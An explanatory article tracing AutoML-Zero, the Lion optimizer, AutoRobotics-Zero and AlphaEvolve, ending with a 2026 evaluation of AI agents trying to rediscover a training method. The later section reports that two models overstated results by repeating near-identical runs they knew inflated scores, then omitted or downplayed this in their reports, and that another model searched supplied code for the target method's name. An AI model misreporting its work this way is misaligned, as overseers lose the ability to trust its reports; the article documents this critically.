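To work out why a program did well, the team first used static analysis to trace the calculations that lead to a prediction and delete every line that doesn't affect them. In the experiments on adapting to different tasks, they then looked for pieces of code that had evolved independently in several runs, since these are more likely to be useful. Finally, they removed the interesting pieces to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose.

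For the best image classifier, they tested six pieces of code this way and deleted the two that made no significant difference. One was the sine in Learn, which a reader of the raw program could easily have taken for a discovery. It made little difference because the error lies between -1 and 1, where a number and its sine are fairly close.

### How much the search did from scratch

The title of the paper says that the algorithms evolved "from scratch". In the Humies entry, Real and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the code starts empty, the building blocks are basic operations, and the search has to construct any gradient itself. People had still made several choices:

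- the division into Setup, Predict and Learn, and the loop that calls them
- the rule that only Learn sees the label
- the list of ops
- the size of the memory and the maximum length of each function
- the tasks, and the use of median accuracy to score programs.

Hiding the label from Predict only prevents cheating, but other choices gave the search real help. In particular, the system turns the output into a probability $y$ with the sigmoid function, $y = 1/(1+e^{-o})$, before Learn runs. If $y^*$ is the label, the usual loss for such predictions is

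$$L = -y^* \log y - (1 - y^*) \log(1 - y),$$

and its derivative with respect to the output is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o} = y - y^*.$$

The derivatives of the logarithm and the sigmoid cancel almost completely, so a program can get the exact error signal with one subtraction. The search did have to find that subtraction and everything after it, but the team's choice of the sigmoid made the first step of the gradient about as easy as it could be.

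"From scratch" is therefore a fair description of the code inside the three functions, but less so of the whole experiment, because people designed the learning framework beforehand and did the repairs and final tuning afterwards.

The evolved techniques were also familiar. In the blog post, Real and colleagues wrote, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms," and called the work preliminary and its setting a toy scenario. *Optimization of Neural Network Designs* also treats the experiments as preliminary, and suggests that the approach's main strength may be customising learning methods to particular domains and constraints.

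### The Humies award

The Humies reward results of evolutionary computation that can compete with human work, and an entry has to meet at least one of eight criteria. Real and colleagues entered AutoML-Zero under criterion F, which asks for a result at least as good as one that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it. They listed six:

- stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small group of examples
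- linear regression
- bilinear models
- an equivalent of weight averaging
- regularisation by adding noise to the input
- gradient normalisation.

The criterion suits a rediscovery because it doesn't require the result to be new. Linear regression, for instance, is more than two hundred years old. The team did not claim criterion D, which covers results that would be publishable as new science regardless of how they were produced.

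AutoML-Zero won the Gold Award at the Humies in July 2021, a year after the paper came out (Humies, 2021). The judges chose it from 20 entries and six finalists at an online evolutionary computation conference, and the prize was $5,000 (SIGEVOlution, 2021).

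## From AutoML-Zero to AI systems that do machine learning research

The best program AutoML-Zero evolved was far behind the image classifiers of 2020. The newsletter The Batch overstated this result in *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, where it reasoned that a search able to find nearly state-of-the-art models might well find techniques that people had not thought of. Real and colleagues came closer to describing what they had done when they wrote in their Humies entry that AutoML-Zero "aims to rediscover machine learning itself".

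Two projects from 2023 built directly on AutoML-Zero. In one, Real, Liang and Le joined a larger Google team that searched only for an optimizer, starting from the best existing one. In the other, Real worked with robotics researchers to evolve whole programs from scratch, as AutoML-Zero had.

### Lion: searching only for the optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Plain gradient descent is the simplest. AdamW, the usual choice for large networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (called momentum) and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients still move a useful distance. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (called weight decay).

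In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) name AutoML-Zero as their inspiration but note that it was tested on toy tasks. They wanted an optimizer that would improve the best existing models, so they supplied the network, the loss and the gradient, and evolved only the function that computes the change to the weights from the weights, their gradients and the learning rate. This function could use 45 mathematical functions and two stored variables per weight, the same number of variables that AdamW needs.

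The search had a warm start, with an initial population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. This was justified because the best of more than 2 million programs tried in a random search was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution from AdamW also beat a search that could only change AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times the compute, so the improvement didn't come from better settings alone.

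Real and colleagues expected loops and function calls to improve future versions of AutoML-Zero. Chen and colleagues tried both, along with conditional statements, in preliminary experiments and saw no improvement.

Testing an optimizer means training a network with it, which took up to 20 minutes on a TPU v2, one of Google's AI chips, even for the small proxy tasks. AutoML-Zero needed only milliseconds per program. Each search ran on 100 chips for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them because about 89% duplicated earlier programs. Five searches started from AdamW, and another round of searches started from the best program found so far, for a total of about 3,000 chip-days.

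### Catching programs that only fit the proxy tasks

The real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks, so a program could do well in the search and fail on the real jobs. The team monitored this with larger validation tasks. In a typical run, scores on the proxy tasks kept rising while scores on the larger tasks eventually began to fall. The decline started early in half of 50 runs, and the runs where it started late tended to produce better optimizers.

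To choose among the candidates, the team tested them on a task about ten times larger than the proxy, then tested those that beat the baseline on a task about a hundred times larger. This selection process was more demanding than AutoML-Zero's, which used new pairs of classes but kept the tasks small.

### From the evolved program to Lion

The winning program still contained unnecessary steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which the team removed. With $g$ for the gradient and $v$ for the stored average, its core was

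$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}, \qquad v \leftarrow 1.109\,m - 0.109\,g.$$

Dividing a number by the square root of its square leaves only its sign. The last formula also simplifies, because $m$ is a mixture of $g$ and $v$. Substituting for $m$ gives $v \leftarrow 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$, an ordinary running average.

Chen and colleagues first rounded 0.899 and 1.109 to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives $0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$ instead. They credit the search with this 0.99, but the rounding shortens the average's memory from roughly 330 steps to 100, so the published value is partly a human choice.

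The result is Lion, short for EvoLved Sign Momentum. Writing $m$ for the stored average from here on, each step computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= \operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g),\\
w &\leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w),\\
m &\leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay.

Suppose $m = 0.5$ and $g = -2$. The mixture is $0.45 - 0.2 = 0.25$, so $u = 1$ and the weight goes down by $\eta$, ignoring weight decay. With $g = -20$ the mixture is $-1.55$, and the weight goes up by the same amount, because the update uses only the mixture's sign. Since every weight moves by the full $\eta$ at every step, Lion needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW, about a tenth as large in the team's examples. Lion also saves memory, because it stores one average per weight while AdamW stores two.

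People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign. Lion differs in mixing the gradient and the momentum in one proportion for the update and another for the momentum it stores. When the team used a single average for both, a small vision transformer (an image network with an architecture also used for language) reached about 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.5% for Lion and 78.9% for AdamW.

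### Lion's gains and null results

The table shows some of the ImageNet results. The older optimizer is AdamW, except in the last row, where it is Adafactor, which uses less memory.

| Model | Older optimizer | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| Same, with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| BASIC-L, an image-and-text model, without ImageNet training | 85.7% | 88.3% |

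The BASIC-L result was two points above the previous record. Lion also matched AdamW's final image quality on one image generation task with 2.3 times fewer steps, and Google used it in a model that predicts clicks on search ads. The largest claimed reduction in compute, a factor of five for pre-training on a huge photo collection, comes from comparing a smaller network trained with Lion to a larger one trained with AdamW.

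Chen and colleagues found that Lion made little difference on ResNets. It was about as good as AdamW for the base model of a text-to-image system and for a language model that fills in missing words. When they trained language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on a large internal dataset, the models trained with Lion and those trained with Adafactor predicted text equally well. The Lion models scored somewhat higher on question-answering and similar tasks, but the team considers text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the data is plentiful and good.

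Later comparisons on language models fit the null results better than the gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned eleven optimizers separately and found that Lion stayed close to AdamW, with a slowdown of at most 5%, but fell further behind as the models grew. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) found that Lion could beat AdamW on a small model with large batches or a longer warm-up, but scaled poorly to 720 million parameters. In *PowerStep* (2026), Lion came close to AdamW at the lower learning rate recommended for Lion and became unstable at higher ones.

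Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on two smaller text datasets, where Lion's advantage grew with model size and reached a twofold speed-up at 731 million parameters. Weak baselines may explain some of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues made AdamW twice as fast in one widely copied setup just by changing the learning rate. But Chen and colleagues did tune AdamW's learning rate, so weak baselines can't fully explain the disagreement unless their tuning missed something.

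The search space probably limited Lion as well. Lion computes each weight's update separately, while the fastest optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested all multiply gradients by matrices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of these, the human-designed Muon, as the first serious challenger to AdamW and lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their search lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order optimizers, the family in which much of the matrix-based work began.

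### AutoRobotics-Zero: still from scratch

*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park et al., 2023) describes evolved programs that control a simulated four-legged robot. At a random moment, all the motors in one leg stop working, and no sensor reports it. The programs kept the robot walking, while two kinds of carefully tuned neural network failed to learn this. Once running, the programs adjust their behaviour through their own memory, without labels or rewards. They can also call functions that evolve alongside the main code. These functions improved the results, so the extensions that did nothing for Lion may still be useful where a program has to switch between behaviours.

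### AlphaEvolve: a language model makes the changes

AutoML-Zero and the Lion search both changed programs blindly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gives this job to a large language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following cycle:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result.
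2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other good programs for inspiration.
3. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the person has provided.
4. A Gemini model proposes specific edits to the parent's code.
5. The system runs the new program, scores it and stores it in the database.

The loop is still evolutionary. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the scoring function as the measure of fitness. Since the system runs every proposal, a wrong suggestion usually just gets a low score.

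The language model's edits are very different from AutoML-Zero's mutations. In an illustrative example, a model asked to improve an image classifier adds several blocks of layers to a convolutional network and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, with the explanation that AdamW is generally better. AutoML-Zero could not express a convolution, and a blind search would need many lucky mutations to write AdamW. The language model can switch to AdamW in one edit because its training data describes AdamW.

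| | AutoML-Zero | Lion search | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Empty programs | AdamW | A program from the user |
| Source of changes | Random mutation | Random mutation | Language models |
| Candidates | About a trillion per experiment | 200,000 to 300,000 per search | Thousands can be enough |
| Cost of testing one | Milliseconds | Up to 20 minutes on one chip | Up to about 100 compute-hours |

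A system that makes better guesses can test thousands of candidates instead of a trillion, so it can use more compute on each one and test it on something much closer to the real problem.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result also involved a learning procedure. Novikov and colleagues started it from a standard gradient-based program for finding ways to multiply matrices, with an initialiser, a loss function and the Adam optimizer. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed all three and added random noise to the gradients. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. For some other matrix sizes, the results improved further when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program.

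Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light called AlphaEvolve "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation had taken up about 5% of the training time. The change made the calculation run faster on the hardware but did not alter the learning algorithm. It is a real but small case of an AI system improving the training of its successors. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system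 as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

### A rediscovery test for language models

AlphaEvolve needs a person to choose the problem and write the scoring function. The AI Scientist and its second version, both cited in *The Little Scientist* (2026), are meant to automate the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested how well current models handle a complete project of this kind. Their evaluation, InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, asked agents to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Owen and Bye compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. As in AutoML-Zero's experiments, the agents had to match something people had already found.

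Two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and had no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. It achieved 15% when compared at similar training times and counting only gains made within the rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

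Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and their reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Keeping the best of many noisy scores inflates the results of any search, including AutoML-Zero. Real and colleagues dealt with this by re-testing the evolved programs on new data. When an AI agent writes its own report, someone has to discover the problem before they can correct for it.

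The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because SDPO worked and was published, while many human attempts to invent a training technique fail. Owen and Bye don't say how often a human team with the same budget would succeed. The result also comes from one task and two models that already have successors.

Memorisation makes the successors difficult to test. Before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, new models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO and searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO". Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have invented the method.

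AutoML-Zero could not have recalled backpropagation from existing papers, because it searches by random mutation. Human knowledge could enter only through the setup, which anyone can inspect. A language model has been trained on an enormous number of papers, and there is no comparable list of what it remembers. A fair test of rediscovery therefore has to use a method newer than the model's training data, and it soon stops being fair as newer models are trained on papers about that method.

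The newer models did not match the original SDPO result, and neither did Fable 5 when given the text of the paper. Carrying out the idea was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast and expect to repeat the test.

### Can search replace human design?

This history can be read as evidence that search and computing power can take over from human designers. Jeff Clune made a similar case in *AI-GAs* (2019), a year before AutoML-Zero, arguing that algorithms that generate AI might be the fastest path to general AI and noting that Darwinian evolution had produced human intelligence. AutoML-Zero supports a small part of this argument by showing that a search can assemble a working learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations. AutoRobotics-Zero adds a case where programs evolved from scratch did better than standard neural networks,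 though only in simulation.

The other reading is that the approach became useful when researchers put human knowledge back in. The search that found Lion started from AdamW and was given gradients. AlphaEvolve starts from a working program and uses a model trained on what people have written. This reading fits the record better so far, because the results that Google uses came from the searches with the most help. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from that help. Chen and colleagues' failed random search, for example, lacked both AdamW and evolution, so it can't show what evolution would have achieved from an empty start with the same budget.

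Language models also blur the distinction. Their knowledge comes from people, but engineers didn't select it and code it into the search by hand the way they did with AutoML-Zero's ops. The models learned it through large-scale training, which also replaces manual design with computing power. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models, so further progress in general-purpose AI should improve this kind of search even without changes to the search itself.

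Quoc Le, who worked on both AutoML-Zero and Lion, founded Discovery Loop in 2026 with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals to pursue that combination. The company plans to use frontier models to propose, run and learn from thousands of experiments in parallel, starting with machine learning research and using the results to improve its own systems. It expects the approach to work for any problem in science and engineering with measurable outcomes.
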